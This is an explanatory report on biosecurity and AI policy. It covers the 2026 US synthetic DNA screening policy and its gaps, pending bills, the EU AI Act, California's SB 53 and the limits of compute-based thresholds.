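In the United States, screening was voluntary until recently. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

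- screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New machines will have to block any job that a verified screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving it for up to five years, and the violation can count against their institution.

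Drew Endy of Stanford called the change from voluntary to verified screening of synthetic DNA orders real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of coverage in Science. But the policy applies only to people with federal funding. Safety researchers worry about novices working alone without a grant, who can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen.

Some suppliers may screen that novice's orders anyway. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, though NTI points out that nothing requires this. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can charge less than those that do.

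王 reports other gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that many benchtop machines are already in use. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. It also doesn't apply outside the United States, and people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would reduce the harm from any outbreak, including a natural one.

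Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend synthetic DNA screening beyond federal grantees. NTI wants Congress to combine them into a law that covers every supplier. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in controls that fall on another industry, but leaders of American synthetic DNA companies also signed. Responsible suppliers would benefit if their competitors had to screen too.

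A US law could also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign companies may adopt American standards to sell in the US, even without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

It isn't clear how much screening would be enough. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) propose that by 2030, more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would catch a dangerous order. More than a quarter might not, so Monrad and colleagues also propose policies that keep criminals from working out which companies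 those are. They also want genetic material to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to get.

Hacking and image abuse face similar barriers, though not physical ones. A second login check stops a stolen password from working no matter which model the attacker used, and a social media platform can remove an abusive picture made with any app. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such defences shift the burden of a danger that AI developers helped create onto the rest of society, while the developers keep the profits.

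### What do the laws act on?

Laws on advanced AI mostly focus first on the model and its developer. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, autonomy, available tools and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a large reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

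Tools and reach are partly matters of usability. The code of practice that accompanies the Act addresses usability more explicitly. It counts lowering the barriers for would-be attackers as part of the risk from chemical and biological weapons, and asks developers to consider how they release a model as well as what it can do. The code is voluntary, and the Act's main trigger is still the amount of computing.

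California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find in a substantially similar form without an AI model.

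That exclusion could matter a great deal for novices. Much of a model's help consists of finding published knowledge, explaining it and fitting it to the user's problem. If a court read the exclusion broadly, the law might not cover some of what makes a model useful to someone without training.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect policy elsewhere. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, and *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) describes all three states as relying on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws require companies to disclose how they manage the risk but mostly let them choose the controls.

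Congress is considering stronger measures. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, used the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the bill's two original sponsors, said its duties would depend on the developer's size and include independent audits. Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

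Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare that revision with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main control |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a developer can release an advanced model |
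| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which seems aimed more at models that act on their own than at models that do what a criminal asks. Anthropic has circulated its own draft. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers that draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

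The three federal proposals apply mainly when a developer builds or releases a model. That is the right time to catch a jump in capability, and the only time if the developer plans to publish the weights. The proposals are less suited to catching a change in usability. A company can build an easy-to-use agent around an existing model without training a new one, and doing so would not trigger thresholds based on computing power.

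Compute thresholds can also miss specialist tools. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that policymakers had chosen 10²⁶ operations rather arbitrarily. Biological tools can be powerful with far less training compute than that. Righetti and colleagues note that three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, an open-source tool that predicts the structures of biological molecules as accurately as AlphaFold 3.
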